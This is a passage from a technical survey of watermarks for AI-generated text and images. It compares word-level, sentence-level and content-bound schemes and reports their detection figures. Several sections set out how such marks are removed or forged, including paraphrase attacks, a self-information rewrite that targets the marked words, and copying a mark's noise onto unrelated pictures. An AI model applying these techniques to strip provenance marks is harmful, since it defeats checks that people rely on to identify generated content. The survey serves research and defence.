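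A mark that leaves average probabilities unchanged should not lower average accuracy, so the figure of 2.7 needs an explanation. Ye and colleagues attribute it to earlier marked words, which lead the text away from the passage. In their example, the model writes "session" instead of "meeting", then attends less to the source and gets the date wrong. But a distortion-free mark should steer the model towards the right answer as often as away from it. Tuning the strength to reach 90% detection may have made the SynthID-style mark no longer distortion-free.

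SWEET, a red-green variant that marks only high-entropy positions, lost 15.0 points, more than the ordinary version. Leaving the facts unmarked worked much better. Ye and colleagues extracted names, dates, numbers and identifiers from the passage and removed the bias from those tokens. After they raised the strength again to restore 90% detection, the red-green mark lost 2.4 points instead of 12.9. Also strengthening the model's attention to the relevant part of the passage reduced the loss to 0.9 points. Keeping the mark out of the valuable words was thus the most reliable way to protect them, but it also lets an attacker preserve every fact while replacing the words that hold the mark.

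### Anchoring a mark to the important words

Yoo and colleagues leave a text's keywords unchanged and use them to locate a neighbouring word that carries the mark. Their method edits finished text, which may be human-written, and can also use certain grammatical relations to locate the word. A language model that fills in blanks proposes replacements for that word. The software sorts the best few alphabetically and inserts one, and the choice encodes part of a message. To recover the message, a reader repeats the procedure and checks which candidate is in the text.

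The anchors proved stable when Yoo and colleagues deleted, inserted or replaced 5% of the words in film reviews. The keywords still pointed to the right positions in 94% to 97% of cases, compared with 61% to 66% for an earlier method without anchors. But recovering the message also requires the model to propose the same list of candidates, which it bases on the surrounding words. After Yoo and colleagues trained it to ignore small changes nearby, 16% to 20% of the message bits were still wrong at this level of editing, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not test paraphrasing, which may change the grammar that some of the anchors depend on.

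Their examples also show why they leave keywords unchanged. The earlier method changed the actress Ida Lupino's name to "Ada" Lupino in a film review, yet an automatic check of how well the meaning was preserved scored the result 0.993 out of 1. Scores like this barely drop when a change ruins the sentence for a reader. The method in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) follows the same rule, keeping names fixed and replacing other words with synonyms.

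### What it costs to mark fewer words

A provider could instead mark only the words that matter, just as some image methods mark only the main subject. The difficulty is again getting enough evidence. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the model picks green words 70% of the time wherever the mark is active.

| Marked words | Green words | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 |
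| 40 | 28 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 |

If only 40 of the 200 words in a text are important enough to mark, 28 green words give a z-score of about 2.5. One unmarked text in 120 has at least that many by chance, which is too often for a teacher who wants to accuse a student or a platform that checks millions of posts. To reach a z-score of 4, the model would have to make 33 of the 40 words green. The detector must also be able to identify those 40 words. If it counts all 200, the other 160 contribute about 80 green words by chance, and the z-score falls to 1.1.

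*SpARK* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) overcomes the shortage by making each marked word stronger evidence of the mark. One version marks only the word that follows a verb, a noun or a determiner such as "the" or "a". Marking the verb itself would not work, because the replacement might not be a verb, and the detector would then look in the wrong place. At each marked position, the model may choose only from a green list that holds 5% of the vocabulary. Four green words in a row would then occur by chance only once in 160,000 times, whereas a list holding half the vocabulary would need 16 in a row to reach one in 65,000.

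The drawback is a much narrower choice at each marked position. Hoang and colleagues measured quality by how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. On summaries by Llama 2, this score fell by about 11% when the mark followed verbs or determiners and by 22% when it followed nouns. With the six other red-green variants, it fell by 23% to 51%. Nearly all marks were detectable in every case. The method works less well on short answers, which may not contain enough suitable words.

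The three anchors differ most under paraphrase. After a model paraphrased the texts, the detector still found 74% of the marks placed after determiners, compared with 54% for verbs and for nouns. Hoang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but a plausible reason is that the word after "the" or "a" is usually a noun or an adjective. These words carry much of the meaning, so a paraphrase would be more likely to keep them. This is some of the best evidence that marks in meaningful words last longer, but it is limited. A stronger paraphrase that also reordered sentences lowered the rate to 67%, and on another model, some schemes that mark every word survived slightly better.

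### How much signal a predictable word can hold

Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, work out the most that any distortion-free mark can gain from a predictable word. They consider detectors that give each word a score of 0 or 1, and they measure the gain as the rise in the average score over that of unmarked text. Let λ be the highest probability that any single word may have, with λ at least 50%, and let m be the size of the vocabulary. In the worst case allowed by that limit, the gain is at most

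m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1)),

which for a large vocabulary is almost exactly (1 − λ)/2. The intuition is that a distortion-free mark has to leave the most likely word in place λ of the time, so it can only steer the remaining 1 − λ. The factor of one half arises because even the best possible scoring table gives any two words different scores only about half of the time. The right-hand column converts the limit into text length, assuming that unmarked words score 1 half of the time.

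| Probability of the most likely word | Largest gain in the average score | Words needed for an average z-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 64 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 256 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 160,000 |

The red-green scheme gets more than this from the 99% word, about 0.017, but only by producing more wrong words. Tsur and colleagues report that in routine tasks, one word has at least half the probability in over 90% of the choices that Llama and Mistral models make. The limit therefore applies to most of a text, and a few open choices supply much of the evidence.

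The limit holds only for scores of 0 and 1. Tsur and colleagues' second method, HeavyWater, draws the scores at random from a distribution in which most values are small and a few are very large. An unlikely word then tends to appear when its score is very high, so its few appearances give strong evidence of the mark. On coding tasks, replacing the red-green rule with their methods raised the strength of the evidence, measured as the negative logarithm of the p-value, by up to 250%. The methods can do this without changing the average probabilities, but a word with a probability of 100% still provides no evidence.

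*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) shows that text can carry a mark with a mathematical guarantee even when the model has little freedom in choosing words. Earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This scheme needs only a constant fraction of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch to have one bit of entropy each, the equivalent of a free choice between two words. It hides a pseudorandom code in those choices, like the code that Gunn and colleagues put into the noise of an image generator. Nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish marked from unmarked output, provided that recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe.

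The mark survives the replacement of almost half of the tokens, provided that chance determines which tokens change. The attacker may decide in advance how to replace each token, for instance with a synonym. If the attacker also picks which tokens to change, Mazor and colleagues guarantee that the mark survives only when a small fraction is edited, and this guarantee rests on a less established assumption. They also point out a limit that applies to every scheme. If a text is a series of choices between "Zero" and "One", an attacker who changes up to half of the words can turn it into any of at least half of all possible series. A detector that catches all of these would also flag at least half of all random series.

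### Code as a test case

Most tokens in a program have to be right. After "import numpy as", for example, the model almost always writes "np", so the entropy is only 0.048 bits. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks only the positions with high entropy, and its detector ignores the rest. Earlier methods of this kind, including SWEET, needed the original model to find those positions. Gu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict from the preceding text whether the entropy is high or low, which reduces the size of the model needed for detection from 15.5 billion parameters to 130 million. They tested the method on two collections of programming tasks, with false positives below 5%.

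| | HumanEval: working programs | HumanEval: marks detected | MBPP: working programs | MBPP: marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 33% | – | 38% | – |
| Red-green, every token | 25% | 65% | 24% | 72% |
| SWEET, with the original model | 30% | 79% | 32% | 54% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29% | 79% | 30% | 53% |

Leaving the predictable tokens unmarked kept many more programs working. On the first collection it also improved detection, because the detector no longer counted tokens that held no signal. On the second, detection dropped from 72% to 53%. On both, a marked model still wrote fewer working programs than an unmarked one. These marks are biased, so distortion-free ones should break fewer programs. But they would still have to rely on the few positions where the next token is not predictable.

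### Turning entropy against the mark

An attacker can use the link between entropy and marking as well. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, start from the fact that providers put their marks where the model has several good options. Words chosen at such points also tend to be less predictable to another model that reads the text. Self-information measures how unpredictable a word is,

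I = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that a model assigns to the word given the words before it. A word with a probability of 50% has a self-information of 1 bit, and one with 1% has 6.6 bits. The attack uses this number to estimate which words are likely to hold the mark and rewrites those. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against seven recent schemes, at a cost of $0.88 per million tokens. Cheng and colleagues needed neither the key nor access to the marked model, and small models that run on a phone were sufficient.

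The guarantee of Mazor and colleagues does not cover this attack, because the attacker chooses which words to change instead of changing them at random. A provider also cannot easily hide the marked positions, because any model with similar knowledge of the language can estimate where the word choices were free. If the provider moved the mark into predictable words to avoid the attack, it would face the limits on signal and the errors that Ye and colleagues measured.

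The estimate is imperfect because the attacker's model does not see the original prompt. A client's name or a sales figure from the prompt can look as surprising as a free choice of adjective. An attacker who rewrites the most surprising words may therefore change some of the valuable ones, and has to check afterwards that the names and figures are still right. Checking takes little effort for someone who still has the original text.

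## Can a mark carried by whole sentences survive paraphrase?

An attacker doesn't have to work out which words hold a mark, because an ordinary paraphrase changes enough of them. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Dipper to rewrite whole paragraphs, with separate settings for how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. They used it on 300-token texts that GPT-2 XL, a small older model, had written with the red-green mark. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found all of the original texts and 97.1% of the lightly reworded ones, but only 57.2% of those that were heavily reworded and reordered.

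Dipper changes the words of a text but mostly keeps its meaning. Several researchers have therefore moved the mark from the choice of words to the choice of sentences, so that an attacker would have to change the meaning to remove it.

### Choosing sentences by region

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SEMSTAMP*, mark a text one sentence at a time:

1. An encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Hou and colleagues trained it further on sentences and their paraphrases to bring each pair closer together.
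2. Three secret planes through the origin cut the space of vectors into 2³ = 8 regions. The region of a sentence depends on which side of each plane its vector lies.
3. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random number generator, which picks two of the eight regions as allowed.
4. The language model writes a candidate for the next sentence. If its vector falls in an allowed region, the software keeps the sentence. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

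The detector splits a text into sentences, works out the allowed regions in the same way and counts the sentences that fall in them. Take a marked text of 20 sentences, all in allowed regions, and suppose that 14 still are after a paraphrase. Chance alone would put 20 × ¼ = 5 there, with a standard deviation of √(20 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 1.94, so

z = (14 − 5) / 1.94 ≈ 4.6.

Only about one unmarked text in 34,000 would do as well by chance.

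With a quarter of the space allowed, the model needs about four candidates per sentence. Hou and colleagues also reject candidates that lie close to a plane, since a small change in wording could push them across. The cosine between a candidate's vector and the direction perpendicular to each plane must be at least 0.02 in absolute value. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in absolute value, so about 58% of candidates pass at one plane and about 19% pass at all three. This raises the expected number of candidates from four to about 20. Hou and colleagues report an average of 13.8, and generation took 20.9 times as long as without a mark.

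They tested the mark on 200-token news texts from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Three other models paraphrased these texts sentence by sentence. The table shows the share of marked texts detected at 1% false positives.

| Paraphraser | Red-green | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, choosing the version with the fewest word pairs from the original | 5.9% | 31.3% |

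SemStamp does better than the word mark against the stronger paraphrasers, especially when they avoid the original wording. But GPT-3.5 still removed two-thirds of the marks without changing the order of the sentences, so paraphrasing moves the sentence vectors more than the method allows for. Against Pegasus, the sentence mark was hardly better than the word mark, even though Hou and colleagues had trained the encoder on Pegasus paraphrases.

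### The dependence on order

Seeding from the previous sentence keeps the allowed regions changing, which makes them somewhat harder to learn from a collection of marked texts. But every check then depends on two sentences. If a paraphrase leaves 80% of sentences in their original region, only 64% of neighbouring pairs stay intact. Other sentences land in an allowed region by luck, which brings the pass rate to about 71%, or 14 out of 20, as in the example. If the same two regions were allowed throughout, about 83% of sentences would pass and the z-score would be about 6.0.

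Reordering does much more damage. Shuffling the 20 sentences without changing a word leaves every vector unchanged, but the detector now checks most sentences against the wrong regions. If all eight regions are equally common, one sentence in eight follows a sentence from the right region by chance, and a quarter of the others pass anyway. About seven of the 20 sentences therefore pass, which gives a z-score of about 1. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their mark does not withstand reordering.

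Moving sentence boundaries also disrupts the count. According to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026), splitting one sentence disturbs three checks. Merging two sentences can disturb two checks and leaves the detector with fewer sentences to count. A word-level mark does not depend on sentence boundaries.

### Marks that ignore order

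*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same allowed region for every sentence in a text. A secret key fixes two directions in the space of vectors, and for each response the software randomly picks an allowed side of each. The model writes 64 candidates for every sentence. The software discards those on the wrong side of either direction, which leaves about a quarter, and favours the ones well away from the boundary. When Huo and colleagues removed this preference from the scoring, detection after a demanding rewrite fell from 92.8% to 68.8%.

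The detector has no record of which sides the software picked, so it infers them from the text. For each direction, it adds up the sentence scores and takes the side that the total favours. Shuffling the sentences doesn't change the totals. But every text, marked or not, favours some side. With 12 unrelated sentences, the larger side would hold 7.4 of them on average, and an unmarked text that keeps to one topic may have nearly all of its sentences on one side. The detector therefore needs a high threshold to tell marked texts from unmarked ones.

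Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, use a single secret direction ω and no regions. The detector adds up the sentence vectors x₁, x₂, … and measures how far the sum points along ω:

A = Σ xₜ and Z = ω·A / ‖A‖.

At each step the model again writes 64 candidates, and the software keeps the one that would give the text so far the highest Z. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, reordering whole sentences doesn't change Z. In a second version, the first sentence determines whether the text leans towards ω or away from it, and the detector accepts either.

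Dividing by ‖A‖ prevents repeated sentences from counting as new evidence. Suppose each of 12 sentences scores 2 along ω. If their vectors are at right angles, ‖A‖ is √12 and Z is 24/√12 ≈ 6.9. If their average similarity is 0.3, ‖A‖ rises to about 7.2 and Z falls to 3.3. If all 12 are identical, Z is 2, the same as for one sentence. The mark is therefore strongest in texts with varied content.

For text written without the key, Z follows a standard bell curve, but only on average over all possible keys. A provider uses one key for a long time, and texts on the same topic have similar vectors. If a topic lies along ω, everyone who writes about it would get a high score. Calibrating the threshold on a broad collection of texts keeps the average false-positive rate at 1%, but the rate for writers on an unlucky topic could be much higher. Gumma and colleagues tried 100 keys on text marked with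 other keys and found an average false-detection rate of 1.07%, but we can't tell from an average how the errors are spread over topics. Diaa and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they fixed the allowed regions in a later version of SemStamp. The z-score threshold for 1% false positives rose from 2.84 to 4.02.

*AliMark* (2026) encodes a secret sequence of bits in successive sentences but tolerates changes to their order. Its detector tries several versions of the text with sentences merged or split and looks for the best alignment with the sequence.

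### Detection after a full rewrite

A model with 24 billion parameters wrote book summaries and news texts. Huo and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each text as a whole, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to avoid the original words and phrases. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate.

| Mark | Summaries, untouched | Summaries, plain rewrite | Summaries, new wording | News, untouched | News, plain rewrite | News, new wording |
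|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 100% | 64.0% | 34.4% | 100% | 77.7% | 29.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 99.2% | 44.1% | 25.1% |
| SemStamp | 96.0% | 49.8% | 39.8% | 95.1% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
| SAMark | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% | 76.8% |

SAMark has a large lead when the rewrite uses new wording, but after a plain rewrite of news it is barely ahead of the red-green mark. SemStamp is far behind both on the news rewrite.

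Gumma and colleagues compared marks on 500 news texts from each of three small models. The next table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B at 1% false positives. Pegasus and Parrot paraphrased one sentence at a time, while Dipper and a much larger Qwen model rewrote the whole text. The SemField row is for the version that can lean either way.

| Mark | Untouched | Pegasus | Parrot | Dipper | Full rewrite by Qwen |
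|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 99.6% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 59.2% | 70.6% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% | 31.0% | 8.8% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 81.9% | 83.7% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| SemField | 99.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Both tables suggest that marking sentences is not enough. SemStamp did no better than the red-green mark in most of these tests, while the methods that ignore order kept most of their marks. Some of that gain comes from a stronger signal, because these methods choose the strongest of 64 candidates and SemStamp accepts the first that qualifies.

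SemField's advantage held when Gumma and colleagues fixed each detector's threshold in advance on 10,000 human-written texts, as a provider would have to. SemField then detected 78.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's texts after the full rewrite, while SAMark's rate dropped to 47.0%. Deleting 80% of the sentences left SemField's detection rate at 79% to 84% across the three models. Mixing in human text lowered the rate further, to 21% to 29% when 80% of the sentences were human-written.

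Each of these comparisons comes from the paper that introduced the new method, and in each one the new method came out ahead. The comparisons also included every rewritten text, whether or not it was still a good substitute for the original.

### Counting only useful removals

Diaa and colleagues counted a mark as removed only if the rewritten text escaped detection and kept at least 90% of the content, as judged by a language model. They tested marked news texts of up to about 256 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters. They used existing paraphrasers and also built an attack for sentence marks. This attack changes wording, order and sentence boundaries together, and needs neither the key nor the detector. The table shows the share of marked texts that met both conditions, at 5% false positives. PMark is a distortion-free sentence mark whose detector has to run the model again.

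| Mark | Found in untouched text | Escaped after sentence paraphrase | Escaped after Dipper | Escaped after the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 93.1% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| PMark | 97.2% | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 15.6% | 18.7% | 32.6% |
| k-SwordStamp | 97.0% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

SAMark's figures include texts that the detector would have missed without any paraphrase. It missed 13.8% of the untouched texts, so sentence paraphrase may have added almost no misses. At a 1% false positive rate, it found only 45.7% of untouched texts, far below the 94.5% that Huo and colleagues measured on news. Diaa and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to how the detector infers the preferred sides from the text, which gives high scores to unmarked texts that keep to one topic. Different texts and lengths may account for part of the gap.

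The last row is Diaa and colleagues' own design, an extension of SemStamp. It always allows the same regions, chooses the best of 64 candidates and marks pieces of at most 15 words, split where the meaning shifts instead of at full stops. Gumma and colleagues later tested it at the stricter 1% false-positive rate, and only about half of its marks were still detectable after the large Qwen model fully rewrote the text. They did not check how much content those rewrites kept, so the two results are hard to compare.

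The most useful test of whether the mark is bound to meaning gave the attacker the provider's own detector, including the key. With the largest search, this attacker got 85.4% of k-SwordStamp texts past the detector, but only 46.5% of those kept enough of their content. The overall success rate was therefore 39.7%, compared with 65.5% for the older scheme the design started from. Binding is supposed to make removing the mark damage the content, and this happened in more than half of the texts that evaded detection. An attacker who also checked the quality of each rewrite might do better, but Diaa and colleagues left that case for later work.

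Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, sort attackers by what they know. Some have only the marked text, some also have the original prompt, and some can see the probabilities the marked model gives to each word. Others first collect many outputs to work out which words the mark favours. Li and colleagues tested attacks on six word-level marks but no sentence-level marks, and counted a removal only if an automatic judge rated the rewritten text acceptable.

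Checking the quality of the rewritten text changes which attack does best. On red-green texts from a Mistral model, the self-information attack, which rewrites only the most surprising words, removed 89% of the detected marks, but only 44% of all the texts both lost the mark and passed the quality check. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole text removed 82% of the marks, and 78% of all the texts did both. On the news-style prompts, this request was the most successful attack on each of the six marks when quality counted. When the text had to stay good, attackers who had first learned about the mark often did worse than the best general rewriting. For sentence-level marks, the full-rewrite column is probably the most important.

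### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Krishna and colleagues used an automatic score to measure how similar each paraphrase was to its original, and counted the meaning as kept if the score exceeded 0.76, the average for pairs of human translations of the same novel passage. By this standard, 94.3% of the heavy rewrites of GPT-2 XL's texts kept their meaning. But two translations of a novel can differ a good deal, and scores of this kind can miss serious errors, such as the actress's changed name in Yoo and colleagues' film review.

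Hou and colleagues print sample paraphrases that show the problem. The marked text is a news item about a police inspector who had recently taken over a district. One paraphrase turns part of the report into a quotation from the inspector. Another adds a sentence about his leadership and management skills. Either change would matter to a newspaper, although a student handing in an essay might not care about similar ones.

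Diaa and colleagues' model judge scores recall, detail, additions and contradictions separately, which comes closer to what a user would check. But a text can score 90% and still contain a wrong date. Diaa and colleagues also limited the attacker to a paraphraser with 3 billion parameters, reasoning that anyone with a model as good as the provider's would not need the provider's text. A better paraphraser would probably keep more of the content and so raise the success rates. None of these studies settles the question with human readers, and Li and colleagues state that their quality checks used no independent human annotation.

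Text that leaves little room for variation is harder to paraphrase. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases of translated text were often poor in early tests. This difficulty protects a mark only if the provider can place one in such text.

### Matching against stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the provider stores everything its model writes instead of marking the text. To check a suspect text, software searches the store for the most similar entry and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This method detected 97.8% of heavily paraphrased answers from GPT-2 XL, compared with 55.8% for the red-green detector, both at a 1% false positive rate.

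With 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text. The rate for Wikipedia-like text was 90.0% with one million stored texts, and it fell because a larger store contains more texts on the same subject. The search also worked poorly on short texts, finding fewer than 25% of 20-token paraphrases, and needed about 50 tokens to work well.

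A search by shared words, weighted toward rare ones, found more of the heavily paraphrased answers than a search by sentence meaning, which found only 87.7%. Rare words are often names and technical terms, which a paraphrase has to keep. These low-entropy words can hold little or no watermark, so matching comes closer than any of these marks to using the valuable part of the text as evidence.

The method also requires the provider to keep its users' conversations, and anyone who can query the search can test whether the model ever produced a given text. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers. The method can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and it wrongly flags famous passages that a model has recited from memory. It would presumably also match a person's own essay if they had once asked the model to proofread it. Repeated paraphrase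 weakens detection. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a 75% drop after five rounds, but notes that it is unclear whether the text had lost its original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it.

### Sampling, length and quality

Sentence marks make the model generate far more text than the user receives. Huo and colleagues measured 47 generated tokens per output token for SAMark, compared with one for word-level marks. Each output token took about 0.22 seconds with SAMark and 0.04 seconds with word-level marks. They put SemStamp at about 64 generated tokens per output token, but Diaa and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 candidates per sentence for it. Diaa and colleagues stopped generating at the first acceptable candidate, whereas Huo and colleagues' implementation probably generated the full batch every time. Diaa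 and colleagues' own k-SwordStamp needs 107 candidates per sentence. A provider can generate the candidates in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

Texts also have to be longer, because each sentence counts only once. If 70% of the sentences fall in allowed regions after a paraphrase, the average z-score for SemStamp's rule is about 1.04 × √n for n sentences. That gives 4.6 for 20 sentences, 3.3 for ten and 2.3 for five, and 2.3 is roughly the threshold for 1% false positives. In Huo and colleagues' tests, a sentence had about 23 tokens, so five sentences are about 115 tokens and 20 are about 460. Splitting sentences gives the detector more pieces to count, but the provider must run a round of sampling for each piece.

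Sentence-level marks affect quality differently from word-level marks because the key may choose between two sentences that say different things, and so influence the content as well as the wording. Hou and colleagues found little harm as measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to another model. It was 10.20 with SemStamp, 10.02 without a mark and 12.17 with the red-green mark. But repetition lowers perplexity, and it is the typical fault of marks that always prefer the same region. When Huo and colleagues turned off SAMark's filters against repetition, 29% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 5% with the filters on.

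With the filters, GPT-4.1-mini chose SAMark's news texts over unmarked ones 82% of the time and the unmarked ones 5%. But when it ranked the texts from all the methods together, it placed SAMark's slightly below the unmarked ones, so these judgements are too unstable to show that the mark doesn't reduce quality. Diaa and colleagues' model judge gave SemStamp 80.4 out of 100 and k-SwordStamp 76.2, which suggests that better resistance comes with a moderate loss of quality.

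SemField's results show that a mark resists paraphrase better when the model has more freedom in what it writes. When Gumma and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, from 0.7 to 1.0, the 64 candidates became more varied, and detection after a full rewrite rose from 66.4% to 91.8% for one model. Perplexity also rose, from 6.9 to 34.7, and they warn that the selected sentences can be unnatural and awkward. In a translation, the source text determines what each sentence must say, so the candidates hardly differ. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* found that SemStamp's mark was weak on such tasks even before paraphrasing.

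## Does making a mark depend on the content prevent removal, or only forgery?

Müller and colleagues could move a provider's mark onto an unrelated scene because the pattern in an initial-noise mark does not depend on what the picture shows. A content-dependent mark prevents this kind of forgery, since its pattern fits only the picture it came from. But changing the content enough also invalidates the mark, so content dependence may make removal easier.

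### From a description to a pattern

Arabi, Witter and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, build the starting noise of a picture from a description of it:

1. The software generates an ordinary, unmarked picture from the user's prompt. A captioning model describes this picture in a sentence, and a language model turns the sentence into a vector whose direction represents its meaning.
2. The software divides the starting noise into 1,024 patches. For each patch, a secret key fixes seven random planes through the origin, and the software records on which side of each plane the vector lies. This gives seven bits per patch.
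3. A hash of the seven bits, the patch's position and the key seeds a random number generator, which fills the patch with Gaussian noise.
4. The diffusion model generates the final picture from this noise.

The detector captions the picture it receives and repeats the second and third steps to compute the noise that a picture with this description should have started from. It also estimates the actual starting noise by inversion. A patch matches if the two versions of its noise are less than 2.3 apart. For a 512 × 512 picture, each patch holds 16 numbers, and two unrelated patches are typically 5.7 apart. About one unrelated pair in 14,000 would match.

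The detector's caption never quite agrees with the one that produced the noise, since the final picture differs from the unmarked one. If θ is the angle between the two description vectors, a random plane separates them with probability θ/180°. All seven bits of a patch therefore agree with probability

ρ(θ) = (1 − θ/180°)⁷.

Arabi and colleagues found that angles below about 55° mostly come from related pictures and larger angles from unrelated ones. The formula gives about 80 matching patches at 55°, so their analysis sets the threshold at 79. The table assumes that inversion works perfectly.

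| Angle between descriptions | Share of patches that match | Expected matches out of 1,024 | Chance of reaching 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 13% | 137 | almost 100% |
| 50° | 10% | 105 | 99.8% |
| 55° | 7.8% | 80 | 55% |
| 65° | 4.3% | 44 | under 0.1% |
| 90° | 0.8% | 8 | almost 0% |

A moderate change in the caption's wording thus removes most of the detector's evidence. At 45°, seven in eight patches no longer match, and the mark remains detectable only because there are so many patches. The quality of the description matters a lot for the same reason. When Arabi and colleagues used a vector computed directly from the picture, related and unrelated pictures overlapped. They separated the two cleanly only after training the language model on 10,000 pairs of captions.

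### How much harder forgery becomes

To test forgery, Arabi and colleagues gave the attacker the provider's own model. The attacker recovered the starting noise of a marked picture and generated a new picture from it with a different prompt. On a scale from 0, where the detector is always fooled, to 1, where it never is, SEAL scored 0.71, while Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading both scored 0.

They also pasted a cat onto marked pictures at a random place and size. The cat turned the description by 71° on average and changed the bits of 96% of the patches. A house changed 90% and a person 94%. Even so, the basic test could barely tell edited pictures from unedited ones (AUC 0.55). This is probably because the experiments required only 12 matching patches instead of 79, and the formula still predicts about 30 matches at 71°. The requirement was presumably this low because inversion errors spoil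 many patches that should match.

An additional test raised the AUC to 0.98. For each patch, the software tries all 128 combinations of the seven bits and keeps the noise that fits best. Patches under the pasted cat fit none of the combinations and form one solid block on a map of the picture, whereas ordinary inversion errors are scattered.

Zhu and colleagues got a much worse result for SEAL against forgery. When they used Müller and colleagues' method to copy a mark onto unmarked pictures, the detector accepted 48% of the forgeries at a 1% false-positive rate. This is probably because two unrelated descriptions still agree on about eight patches, as the table shows, while an ordinary unmarked picture matches on almost none. If the threshold is just above the level of unmarked pictures, those few chance matches are enough for a forgery to pass. A threshold of 79 would reject the forgeries,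 but it would also reject many genuine pictures damaged by compression or cropping.

### How much easier removal becomes

Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL is easier to remove than some other marks. In their test, it was still detectable in 98% of pictures after regeneration, compared with 5% to 51% for four older marks. But Zhu and colleagues found that SEAL became ineffective after a diffusion model rebuilt the picture, and after rotation, blurring and cropping. Another attack, which works through the network that compresses pictures for the diffusion model, left SEAL detectable in 37% of cases and Gaussian Shading in all of them. The two groups probably used different attack strengths and decision rules, but the second set of results is the safer basis for planning because an attacker can choose the stronger attack.

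A content-dependent mark also gives attackers an option that other initial-noise marks do not. They can leave the noise nearly intact and change the description. At a threshold of 79, pasting a cat into a corner would void SEAL's mark. Someone trying to pass off a generated street scene as a photograph may find that edit acceptable.

The mark is then invalid but still present in the picture. The search through 128 combinations needs no caption, so a provider could run it on every picture before checking the description. An unmarked picture would match on about nine of the 1,024 patches by chance, while a marked picture with most of its noise intact should match on far more. The detector could then report that the provider's noise is present but doesn't fit what the picture shows. That would be enough to label the picture as generated, and it would warn people against blaming the provider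 for the content. Arabi and colleagues lose this advantage because they run the search only on pictures that have already passed the description test.

### Adjusting the strength of the link

SEAL replaces the whole pattern with one computed from the content. *SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead links an existing mark to the content. It trains a network to compute a string of bits from a picture, so that pictures from the same prompt get nearly the same string and pictures from different prompts get strings that differ in about half of their bits. The provider repeats the string across the starting noise, shuffles the repeated string with a secret key and flips the sign of every noise value where it has a 1. The detector recomputes the string from the picture, undoes the flips and reads the original mark.

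A setting called the mask ratio determines what share of the noise values the string can affect. If the forger's picture has unrelated content, half of those values have the wrong sign. The table applies this to Gaussian Shading, which decodes each bit by a vote among 64 copies. It assumes the forger has copied the noise perfectly.

| Mask ratio | Wrong signs | Bits the detector still reads correctly |
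|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 40% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 79% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A service with 100,000 users needs only about 71% of the bits to match, so the mask has to cover well over 90% of the noise to stop a perfect copy. Real copies contain errors, so a somewhat smaller mask is enough. Gaussian Shading tolerates many wrong signs from any cause, which lets it survive compression but also makes it hard to protect against forgery. The pseudorandom code tolerates far fewer, so it needs a smaller mask.

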